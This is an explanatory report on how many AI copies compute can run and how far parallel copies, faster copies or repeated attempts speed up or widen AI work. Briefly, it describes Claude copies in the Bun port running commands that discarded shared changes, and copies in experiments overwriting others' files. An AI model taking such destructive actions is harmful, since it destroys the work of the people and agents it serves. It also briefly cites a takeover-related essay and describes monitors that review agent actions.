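The 1.25 million worker-years measure the amount of work, not the number of copies running at once. Because copies can run around the clock, about 285,000 of them, each writing ten tokens a second, would do 1.25 million worker-years of work in one calendar year.

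The rule leaves out several things that lower the count. Chips generally spend more time waiting for data when they generate text than when they train. If they reach 40 percent of their top speed in training and 10 percent in generating, the 1.25 million worker-years shrink to about 310,000. A copy also uses compute to read the contract before reviewing it, and each new token takes more compute when the copy has a long file to refer back to. If half the reviews are useless, the count falls by another half.

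Other factors that the rule omits raise the number of copies. Developers now follow the training on text with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the software adjusts the weights towards whatever succeeded. This can take a great deal of compute, which a calculation based on the 30 trillion tokens of text leaves out. Developers also need chips for experiments and failed training runs, so they usually have more chips than the final run required. Because the corrections are large in both directions, the rule gives a rough order of magnitude at best.

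### Counting from the chips already in use

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) starts from an existing stock of chips instead. The research institute, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models. At 5 to 30 percent of their top speed, these chips could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, probably had 50 to 300 billion active weights and so needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. That comes to 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures gave a similar number: four billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other customers, come to 20 trillion. Epoch AI settled on a median estimate of 19 trillion.

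Epoch AI then tried two ways of converting tokens into human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, which makes 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about eight a second. At that rate, OpenAI could have run 80 million digital workers. But on programming tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. That is 28 to 280 tokens a second, enough for only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

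The interval is so wide partly because no single rate for converting tokens into human work fits every task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would take. The 7 million is an estimate of the quantity of work the model could do on tasks it can already handle. Epoch AI warns that OpenAI could not have filled 7 million jobs, because people can do many tasks that the model cannot, however much compute it gets.

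The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a figure of 6.8 million for the whole world, nearly the same as Epoch AI's estimate for one company. It assumes that a digital employee uses 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 a second. One of its three methods estimates how many digital employees the AI industry's revenue of about $90 billion a year would pay for. The agreement with Epoch AI is accidental, because Epoch AI estimated what one company's chips could run, while the revenue method estimates what customers everywhere are buying.

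### Karnofsky's several hundred million

Holden Karnofsky reached a much larger number in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He wrote that whoever creates the first human-level AI could use the computing power that created it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He put this at more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

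Karnofsky gives the calculation in a footnote to the Cold Takes essay. He took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on "biological anchors", which uses the human brain as a guide to how much compute a human-level AI would need. He assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ operations to train and use 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. He chose inputs that fit an early arrival, and he notes that Cotra's central assumptions would have produced even more copies, though at a later date.

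In the contract example, producing 90 trillion tokens at ten a second takes 9 × 10¹² seconds, about 1,100 times less than Karnofsky's figure. The difference arises because Karnofsky's AI needs far more compute for training relative to the compute it needs to run. If his AI also produced ten tokens a second, 10¹⁴ operations a second would be 10¹³ per token, which implies 5 trillion active weights. By the 6ND rule, 10³⁰ operations would train a model of that size on 33 quadrillion tokens, about 1,100 times the 30 trillion in the example. Nobody has that much text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Most of such a training run would therefore have to consist of something else, such as practice on tasks or in simulations.

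The number of copies can be much smaller even with the brain as the yardstick. Epoch AI calculates that if a digital worker needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the brain, OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 of them. (Epoch says this is around 500 times fewer than its own estimate, but its figures imply 70.) At Karnofsky's 10¹⁴, the same chips could run about a million. His estimate of hundreds of millions of copies depends on a training run that would have taken OpenAI's 2025 inference chips about 270 years. If available computing power grows by a factor of 3.75 a year, as Genewein and colleagues' figures for better chips and rising investment imply, a comparable stock of chips could complete that run in one year by about 2030. Karnofsky's figure is therefore not absurd as a claim about the computing power of a future decade.

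Readers of the Cold Takes essay on the EA Forum questioned whether the compute would still be available after training. A developer who owns the chips can reuse them, but one who rented them may have spent the whole budget on training. One commenter replied that investors who fund a speculative project will probably put in at least as much again once it has worked, and that compute keeps getting cheaper in the meantime. This is reasonable if the AI earns money, as Karnofsky assumes.

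He assumes at the outset that the AI has human-level skill, meaning it can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Dividing 10³⁰ by 10¹⁴ doesn't support that assumption, because it gives only the size of the population.

### When one task costs thousands of dollars

In late 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. At its high-effort setting it cost about $3,000 a task. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that Karnofsky's scenario seems much less plausible if the first human-level AIs cost that much to run. A developer with a billion dollars could pay for about 333,000 such tasks. Even if each task replaced a full day of human work, that would be only about 1,300 worker-years.

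For years, developers improved their models mainly by training larger ones, but they can also improve the answers by using more compute on each task. In the version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that Forethought published, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that using more compute per task reduces the number of copies a developer can run on the day a model is ready. If each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks.

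Ord adds that the consequences depend on what the extra compute is for. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, describes an alternative to using it on every customer's request. A developer can have a model reason at length once, then train a new model on the results. If the new model reaches the same answers with less reasoning, most of the extra compute moves back into training, and each copy again needs little compute to run. How far this works has to be tested, but it means that tasks need not always require so much compute.

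Prices have fallen quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite two studies of what developers charge for reaching a fixed benchmark score. One found that the price had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year since 2023, and the other found an average factor of 13 a year across reasoning, mathematics and science. After two years, a task that costs $3,000 would cost $120 if prices fell fivefold a year and about $18 if they fell thirteenfold. The hundredfold penalty in Ord's example would disappear in two years if costs fell tenfold a year, or in a little over three years if they fell fourfold.

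The objection is therefore strongest for the first months after a new ability appears. The studies track the price of a level of performance that AI has already reached, but the first AI that can do a remote worker's whole job will be new, and it may be too expensive to run in large numbers at first. If prices keep falling as they have, that delay will last a few years.

Recent prices for real work are already far below $3,000 a task. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do a programming task for $1 to $10 that would take an engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100. A billion dollars would then buy between 50,000 and 500,000 worker-years. Research is dearer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes a trial in which nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked on a research problem for 800 hours in total and used roughly $18,000 of compute, which is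 $22.50 an hour. At that price a billion dollars buys about 22,000 worker-years. (The $18,000 may include the experiments that the copies ran, as well as the cost of running the copies themselves.)

These prices are for modest orders. Someone who tried to hire ten million copies at once would have to outbid everyone else who wants the chips. In a May 2026 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

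### How fast a single copy can run

So far we have assumed that each copy works at roughly human speed. According to Bostrom, chips cycle ten million times as often as neurons fire, which seems to imply that copies could work far faster.

Comparing the firing rate of neurons with the clock speed of a chip is misleading because billions of neurons operate at the same time, so the brain does a lot between one firing and the next. If a person thinks at eight tokens a second and neurons fire 200 times a second, the brain has time for only about 25 firings in a row per token, while a chip needs tens of millions of cycles.

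The chip spends most of those cycles waiting for memory. For every token, it has to read all the active weights from memory, and it normally can't start on the next token until it has produced the previous one. Suppose a model has 50 billion active weights of one byte each and the chip can read 3 trillion bytes a second, which is roughly what an H100 can do. One copy can then produce at most 60 tokens a second, or about 33 million cycles per token at a clock rate of two billion cycles a second. That is about seven times as fast as a person thinking at eight tokens a second, but the advantage disappears if the model needs seven tokens where the person needs one.

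Most of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused while it waits for memory. An H100 can do around 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and producing 60 tokens a second from this model takes only 6 × 10¹², or 0.3 percent. Engineers therefore run many copies on a chip at once. If the chip applies each weight it fetches to a hundred contracts instead of one, it can produce up to 6,000 tokens a second in total, although each client still receives only 60. Running many copies this way costs much less than running each on its own chip. The saving shrinks with long documents, because the chip also has to fetch a separate record of what each copy has read.

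To make one copy faster, engineers can divide the weights among several chips that read their shares at the same time. Eight chips could ideally speed the copy up from 60 tokens a second to 480, but they must exchange results many times to produce each token. If the exchanges take as long as the reading, each of a hundred copies gets 240 tokens a second, and the eight chips together produce 24,000. Working separately, the same chips could run 800 copies at 60 tokens a second and produce 48,000. Dividing the weights therefore gets the client her review in a quarter of the time, but each token costs twice as much. Adding more chips raises the price further and brings smaller gains in speed, because the exchanges take up a growing share of the time.

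Amodei says the computer clusters projected for about 2027 could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He does not show the calculation, but Epoch AI's numbers allow a check. If human speed is ten tokens a second, each copy would write 100 to 1,000 tokens a second. A million copies would write between 9 and 86 trillion tokens a day, which is about what Epoch AI thought OpenAI's chips could produce daily in 2025. So the amount of compute is not far-fetched, at least for copies of a model the size of GPT-5.

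The speed is harder to accept. GPT-5 needed 28 to 280 tokens for each second of a programmer's work. At that rate, a copy writing 100 tokens a second would work at about 0.36 to 3.6 times human speed, and one writing 1,000 would work at 3.6 to 36 times. Reaching the upper part of Amodei's range would require either a model that uses fewer tokens for the same work or hardware that delivers several thousand tokens a second to one copy. A clock rate in the gigahertz provides neither, though developers are working on both.

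### Ten times more each year

The number of copies that can run will be higher next year than it is today. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the number would be 1,000 times higher by the end of this decade and ten billion times higher in ten years. By then, they write, each AI instance that can run today could become more instances than there are people. Two years of such growth would raise the 12,500 worker-years in the contract example to 1.25 million, even if the model's reasoning got no shorter.

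Every growth rate in the projection is uncertain, and the projection also depends on investment continuing to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. That seems unlikely to last, since it would multiply spending by almost 10,000 in a decade. If investment stopped growing, the number of copies would increase only because the compute needed for a fixed workload falls fourfold each year, and a thousandfold increase would take five years instead of three.

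The multiplication assumes a fixed workload, so it applies only to copies of today's AI or of something equally demanding. Genewein and colleagues concede that more advanced AIs might need much more compute and that a large share of useful work might require such AIs. In cyber-defence, for example, attackers and defenders would both move to the strongest model they could afford, and cheap copies of an old one would be of little use to either. Developers might also use the new compute for AI research or for simulations that generate training data. The steeper falls in price are a less reliable guide than the fourfold figure because they partly reflect competition among sellers, who can't keep cutting prices once their margins are gone.

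### Thirty thousand agents

Counts of copies actually at work are rarer than estimates of how many could run. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), about 30,000 AI agents (copies that carry out tasks with software tools) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. If they run around the clock, they work as many hours as 130,000 full-time employees. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or about one per agent every 80 seconds.

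This is not equivalent to having 130,000 extra researchers. CNA also reports that Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work Anthropic measured. Whether the agents' efforts add up to more than many separate pieces of work depends on how well they can be combined. Supervision takes resources too. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes a monitoring program that checks every action before an agent takes it, and a second one that flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of the most serious cases.

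The count of 30,000 covers one internal platform and leaves out all the copies that work for customers, so Anthropic could run more. A single company therefore already runs tens of thousands of agents at once for its own purposes, which makes the lower estimates of what is possible look safe. The number is still far below the 50 million in Amodei's imagined country. At the research trial's rate of $22.50 an hour, running 50 million agents around the clock would cost about $10 trillion a year. If that cost fell fourfold each year, it would be around $150 billion after three years. Those agents would still have only the skills of April 2026, which fall short of the genius that Amodei assumes.

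## Finishing one task sooner by adding copies or speed

A company with 30,000 agents can do 30,000 separate jobs at once. If agents work together on one job instead, how much sooner they finish it depends much more on the job than on the number of agents.

### Finding the longest chain of steps

Suppose a buyer asks a law firm to check the 500 contracts of a company it wants to acquire. To find out how much of the job it could split among copies of the contract program, the firm can list the steps, estimate how long each would take one copy, and mark which steps have to wait for others.

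| Step | Time for one copy | Waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Read the buyer's instructions and write a checklist | 2 hours | Nothing |
| Review 500 contracts against the checklist | 500 hours | The checklist |
| Look for clauses in different contracts that conflict | 5 hours | All the reviews |
| Write the report | 3 hours | The list of conflicts |

One copy would need 510 hours. However many copies the firm runs, the checklist, at least one review, the search for conflicts and the report must be done in that order. These steps take 2 + 1 + 5 + 3 = 11 hours, so sharing the work can make the job at most 46 times as fast. Five hundred copies would reach that limit, and any more would have nothing to do. Fifty copies would take 20 hours, which is 25 times as fast as one.

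In general, a job takes at least as long as its longest chain, and at least as long as the total work divided by the number of copies. Reorganising the job can shorten the chain, for example by splitting long contracts into sections or looking for conflicts while reviews are still coming in. The chain can also turn out longer than listed. If a review reveals a subsidiary the buyer didn't know about, someone has to obtain and review its contracts too.

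Sharing a task also creates extra work. *SquidAgent* (2026), a paper on dividing work among AI agents, recommends sharing a task only if that would take less time than having one worker do everything. The time for sharing is the slowest worker's time plus the time lost to exploring the same material twice and combining the results. In practice, the rule uses predicted output tokens instead of seconds, because server load and retries make clock times hard to predict.

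### Amdahl's limit and Gustafson's reply

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the best-known argument about this limit in 1967. Call the time one copy needs for the whole job 1, and let s be the serial part, the share of the job whose steps have to wait for one another. If n copies divide the rest evenly, then

time = s + (1 − s)/n

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 10 percent of a task is serial, ten copies finish it 5.3 times as fast as one. A thousand copies need 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009 of the original time, a speed-up of 9.9. Adding copies shrinks only the second term, so the speed-up can't exceed 10, or 1/s for a serial fraction s.

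In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, replied that people who get more processors seldom use them to run the same job faster. They take on a larger job and wait about as long as before. So let the time stay fixed, with a tenth of it going to serial steps and all n copies busy for the rest. In that time they do as much work as one copy would do in

s + (1 − s)·n

times as long. For a thousand copies this comes to about 900.

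The two laws are compatible because Amdahl's is about how fast a fixed job can finish and Gustafson's is about how much work can be done in a fixed time. A law firm with a thousand copies could check far more companies in a week, but Amdahl's law would still limit how quickly it could check one company for a client's urgent acquisition. Gustafson's figure holds only if the serial part doesn't grow with the job. Five hundred contracts make about 125,000 pairs that might conflict, while 500,000 contracts make about 125 billion. If a single copy has to compare every pair, that step takes about a million times as long for a thousand times as many contracts.

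### The cost of coordination

Amdahl's formula leaves out the time workers spend communicating. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, learned that this time matters. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) quotes his observation that "Adding manpower to a late software project, makes it later."

Part of the reason is that the people already on the project have to stop and teach the newcomers. This matters less for AI, since an owner can duplicate an AI together with its notes. Also, the number of pairs who might need to talk grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Ten workers make 45 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500.

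Suppose that people or copies report to one coordinator, who spends 0.0001 of the original job's time on each of them. In a 100-hour job that is 36 seconds per worker. With a serial part of 10 percent,

time = 0.1 + 0.9/n + 0.0001n

The middle term falls as n grows and the last term rises. The total is smallest at n = √(0.9/0.0001), or about 95 copies.

| Copies | Speed-up without coordination cost | Speed-up with coordination cost | Work done in the original time (Gustafson, no coordination cost) |
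|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 9 |
| 95 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 900 |
| 9,000 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 8,100 |

A thousand copies finish the task more slowly than 95, and 9,000 are no faster than one. Organising the thousand copies into three layers, with each leader reading only ten reports, cuts coordination from 10% to 0.3% of the original time and raises the speed-up to 9.6. But each layer passes on only a summary, so the top coordinator may miss something that two copies in distant groups should have told each other.

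Genewein and colleagues expect AI collectives to need fewer layers than human organisations, because copies can exchange information so quickly that a chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee. If each report took a hundredth of the time to handle, the best team size would rise to about 950 copies and the speed-up to 9.8. Faster communication therefore allows much larger teams, but the serial part of the task still limits the speed-up.

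Measured coordination costs differ widely between systems. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) compares two systems for automated research and finds that the coordinator accounts for 1.2 to 2.3 percent of the model cost in one and 6.1 to 7.4 percent in the other. Costs are much higher when every copy reads what all the others write. In a debate among 30 copies, each reads 29 sets of messages. For a small model, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that debate used about 10 to 46 times as many input tokens as self-correction, in which each copy reworks only its own answer. (The count is per "effective agent", which discounts copies that add nothing new.)

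### Speed-ups that teams have achieved

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five copies of the same model, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each team had twenty small programming tasks, such as writing functions for a mathematics library. In the most parallel version, eighteen tasks were independent. In a mixed version, ten tasks formed a chain, and in the most serial version, sixteen depended on one another.

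When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, teams gained most on the parallel version and almost nothing on the serial one, as expected. Even on the parallel version, the typical speed-up was 2.19, while Amdahl's formula allows 3.6 for five copies. The formula sets too low a ceiling for the mixed version, because it assumes that independent work never overlaps with the chain. If all tasks take equally long, one copy can do the ten-step chain while another does the ten independent tasks, so two copies finish twice as fast as one, whereas the formula gives a speed-up of only 1.33.

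When the copies had to divide the tasks among themselves, their median speed-up was 0.88, so a typical team was slower than a single copy. Teams with assigned tasks had a median speed-up of 1.36. Coordination probably looks worse here than it would in larger projects, because the tasks were very short and a few messages took up a large share of the job.

Larger teams can do better on suitable work. The developer of the Kimi K2.5 model, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, claims that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents and cut execution time by a factor of up to 4.5. If both figures come from the same task and coordination is free, Amdahl's formula implies that about 21 percent of the work is serial. *Agensh* (2026) gave groups of copies of a model six hours to reproduce existing software. By the end, one copy passed 19.3 percent of the tests on average, 8 copies passed 20.7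 percent, 32 passed 26.5 percent and 128 passed 28.8 percent. Using 128 times as many copies therefore raised the score by only about half, though larger groups also reached a given score sooner.

### Faster copies instead of more copies

Making each copy faster shortens the serial part too. If a job involves no waiting on outside events, one copy running ten times as fast finishes it in a tenth of the time. When 10 percent of the job is serial, that is slightly faster than a thousand ordinary copies. A thousand copies running at ten times the speed would finish the job 99 times as fast as one ordinary copy.

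In the earlier example, however, making each copy four times as fast by dividing the model among eight chips also doubled the cost of every token. If coordination adds little overhead, six ordinary copies would finish a job with a 10 percent serial part four times as fast as one copy, without raising the cost per token. Extra copies are often the cheaper way to get a small speed-up, but a large speed-up on such a job requires faster copies.

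Speed has a limit of its own when the job has to wait for something the AI doesn't control. A faster legal program still has to wait for the client to answer a question or the court to open. Let w be the share of the original time that goes on such waits, all of it inside the serial part, and let each copy run k times as fast. Then

time = w + (s − w)/k + (1 − s)/(nk)

If w is 2 percent and s is 10 percent, a thousand copies at ten times the speed finish about 36 times as fast as one ordinary copy, and no amount of extra speed or copying can make them more than 50 times as fast. Genewein and colleagues list real time among the fundamental limits that apply even to a superintelligence, because organisms, economies and other systems that nobody can simulate precisely enough run at their own pace.

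Some outside waits can be shortened. A programmer may wait for a compiler, which translates source code into a form that the machine can run. A faster computer shortens that wait, but a faster AI on the same computer doesn't. AI researchers similarly wait for experiments to finish.

### Problems that have to be solved in order

In the acquisition example, a better organised firm could shorten the chain. Nobody knows how to do that for some mathematical problems. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and repeating this a trillion times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding a second computer would barely speed up the calculation.

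The cryptographer Ron Rivest used this in a puzzle he published in 1999, which required about 80 trillion squarings and was meant to take 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary processor. Another group solved it in about two months with hardware built for fast squaring. Using more machines instead of a faster one would have saved hardly any time.

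Computer scientists call a problem inherently serial if a huge number of processors apparently can't solve it much faster than a few can, though nobody has proved that no shortcuts exist. In Rivest's puzzle, someone who knows the prime factors of the fixed number can skip nearly all the squarings.

Recent theory applies this idea to language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so one that answers at once does only a short chain of calculation, however long the question is. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues proved that such a model, if its arithmetic has limited precision, can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can solve any problem solvable by a circuit with about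 as many logic gates as there are steps. In their experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on repeated squaring, especially for models with few layers.

A thousand copies that each answer immediately therefore can't generally replace one copy that reasons for a thousand steps. But we can't infer much about a typical job from a proof about the hardest cases. Much of what a model writes in sequence, such as notes on forty unrelated clauses, could be written in parallel.

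### Porting Bun in eleven days

One of the largest published examples of AI copies sharing a single job is the rewriting of Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, who created Bun, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product. Willison (2026) provides some outside support, having found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed version of Anthropic's coding tool, which uses Bun.

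Sumner, the only engineer supervising, ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The compute cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

The job began with a serial step, in which Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other copies then worked out when each piece of data should be released from memory, and Sumner tried the procedure on three files. After that, the copies could translate the remaining files in parallel, because each copy could see from the old file what its new file had to do, and the guide kept their choices consistent. Two other copies reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that made it.

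Bun's test suite let the copies share the later work as well. It contains more than a million checks and is written in TypeScript, so it worked on the Rust version without changes. A copy could check its repair without asking Sumner, and each failing test was a job a copy could take. The roughly 16,000 compiler errors also served as a list of jobs. Two days after the first run on the test servers, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner later counted 19 new faults that the tests had missed, mostly from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A team writing a new program would have neither the old files nor such a thorough set of tests, and would have to make many design decisions before sharing much work.

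According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the copies wrote the code in about two days and fixed the compiler errors in about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went on getting the program to run and pass its tests. If the copies had written the code instantly, the port would still have taken about nine days. A faster model would not have shortened some of the delays, such as tests that took over a minute or a single slow search that could freeze the disk for minutes.

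Sumner's comparison is with human engineers, so it doesn't show how much faster many copies are than one. A rough guess is possible from his token counts. The copies wrote 690 million tokens, which would take one copy 160 days at 50 tokens a second. They finished in 11 days, about 15 times as fast, which is well below the peak of 64 copies. The speed-up would be higher if the guess included the time one copy would have spent waiting for tests, and lower if it excluded any work the copies undid or repeated.

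### Paying for time with tokens

If a job divides perfectly, copies of an AI can share it and finish sooner while writing the same total number of tokens. In practice, they usually write more. Genewein and colleagues cite recent studies of the tradeoff between finishing sooner and using more tokens when agents are added, and of how it depends on the task and how the agents are organised. These include Ord's essay *Swarm Scaling* and Qi and colleagues' *Economy of Minds*, both from 2026.

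*Avalon-M1* (2026) measures the tokens and time used by a system in which a chief agent hires others. On 11 of 12 benchmarks, the organisation wrote four to eight times as many tokens as a single agent but took only 0.7 to 2.6 times as long. Between 26 and 50 percent of its tokens were on the longest chain of steps that had to happen in order, so dividing the work made it at most about two to four times as fast as writing the same tokens one after another. It reached about the same scores as one agent that thought for longer, in roughly a third of the time. These times come from replaying logs at a fixed 50 tokens a second for every agent, and the advantage could be smaller on busy servers.

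Adding copies can also use many more tokens for little gain in speed. Anthropic's research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. That may be reasonable when many searches can run at once. But in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiments, teams with assigned tasks used 5.83 times as many tokens on the serial version and finished only 1.13 times as fast. When the copies chose their own tasks, token use rose with team size, but the speed-up didn't.

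### Signs that sharing has failed

The simplest test is to time the same job with one copy and with several. When the speed-up is poor, the records usually show why.

Idle copies are a sign that the chain is too long or the tasks are too uneven. An idle copy of an AI should cost almost nothing, unlike an idle employee, but Mieczkowski and colleagues found that copies often kept sending messages and using tokens in rounds where they finished no task. Teams with fixed assignments lost a median of 2.64 seconds a round waiting for a slow copy, compared with 1.42 seconds for teams whose members could pick up unfinished work.

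Merge conflicts arise when two copies change the same thing. In the teams that organised themselves, copies overwrote files that others were editing and started tasks before the work they depended on was ready. Those teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks. Copies also interfered with each other in Bun's port. About two minutes after the full translation began, they used commands that set aside or discarded changes in the folder they all shared. Sumner banned those commands and split the work among four folders, with 16 copies in each.

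Repeated work is harder to see, because every copy looks busy. Several copies may read the same files, solve the same subtask or rewrite code that another copy has finished, and token use then grows faster than the amount of usable work. Some repetition is useful. Engineers who run large computing jobs often give a late task to a second machine and use whichever result arrives first, which takes extra computation but keeps one slow machine from delaying the rest of the job.

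## Solving harder tasks by trying more often or thinking longer

Repeating a task is most useful when a single copy of an AI will probably fail, because another attempt might succeed. If one copy rarely succeeds, enough attempts may still solve the task without any change to the trained model. This would be the most direct way to widen the range of tasks an AI can do by running more copies. The extra compute can also let a single copy reason for longer before it answers.

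### How coverage grows with the number of attempts

Suppose a law firm gives the contract program a set of drafting problems, such as writing a clause that meets the tax rules of three countries at once. The program picks each token partly at random, so its attempts at a problem differ. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

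coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Coverage (also called pass@k) is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over a set of problems. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 percent on every problem, 250 attempts at each will solve about 92 percent of them. When p is small, an even chance of success takes about 0.7/p attempts and a 95 percent chance takes about 3/p. A million copies trying once each would therefore probably solve a problem that a single copy solves once in a million attempts.

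Now suppose that the program has a 10 percent chance of solving each problem in one tenth of the set and no chance of solving the rest. It still averages 1 percent on a single attempt, but its coverage can never exceed 10 percent, because no copy can solve the other 90 percent of the problems. The table adds a third set, with five equal groups of problems and chances of success ranging from 10 percent down to 0.001 percent.

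| Attempts per problem | 1% on every problem | 10% on a tenth, zero on the rest | Five groups at 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 15% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 10% | 75% |

Real sets of problems tend to look like the last column. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found that on each mathematics problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, but the average of that chance over all the problems fell much more slowly. The average fell slowly because problems with tiny values of p stay unsolved long after the others are solved.

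Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that the distribution of p across problems determines how fast the unsolved share falls. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many unsolved. If more of the problems have p near zero, ten times as many attempts might only halve the number unsolved. Anyone planning to run a million copies can therefore learn a good deal from a smaller trial that estimates p for each problem. But a trial can't distinguish a very small p from zero, since ten thousand failures in a row show only that p is probably below 0.03 percent.

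A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce almost any answer. Random typing would too, but a program that picked 100 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need around 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts to produce one particular answer. In practice, "no chance" means a chance too small for any feasible number of attempts, and repeated attempts help only where training has already made the right answer far more likely than that.

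### Ten thousand attempts in 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real faults in published software, with tests that check each repair. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of the faults with one attempt at each, and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43 percent. If the model had had a 15.9 percent chance of fixing every fault on each attempt, 27 attempts at each would have fixed 99 percent of them, so it must have had little or no chance on many.

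Some weak models solved far more problems when given more attempts. Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent of a set of programming-contest problems with one attempt at each and 7.1 percent with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27 to 57 percent on mathematics problems. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any of the contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code.

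Several attempts with a cheap model could also cost less than one attempt with an expensive model. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 percent of the SWE-bench Lite faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7 percent for $51. At the DeepSeek model's price per attempt, the 250 attempts per fault would have cost about $540 in total. That is cheap for a higher score than any single-attempt system had reached, but it is 250 times the cost of one attempt per fault.

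These results are from old models. They show that extra attempts can let a fixed model complete a wider range of tasks, but that sometimes they don't help at all.

### Picking out the right answer

A correct clause among 250 drafts is little use to the law firm unless someone can find it. That takes a verifier, such as a tax lawyer who reads the drafts or, for software, a test suite. Brown and colleagues tested one model on a set of mathematics problems. With 100 attempts per problem, the model solved 82.9 percent of the problems at least once, and with 10,000 attempts it solved 98.4 percent. When they had to choose a final answer without knowing the solution, by taking a vote or using a second model to score the attempts, the method that improved most over the same range went from 40.5 to 41.4 percent correct.

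An imperfect verifier can make extra attempts nearly worthless. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. If the firm keeps generating drafts until one passes, the chance that this draft is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Chance that one attempt is right | Accepted answer is right if f = 1% | Accepted answer is right if f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
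| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

The number of copies doesn't appear in this formula. More copies make it more likely that some draft passes, but they don't make a passing draft more likely to be good. Harder tasks also need a stricter verifier, because the rate of false acceptance has to be well below p, which is smaller for those tasks. Wrongly rejecting good answers does less harm. If a verifier rejects half of them at random and never accepts a bad one, the firm needs twice as many attempts but can still trust the result.

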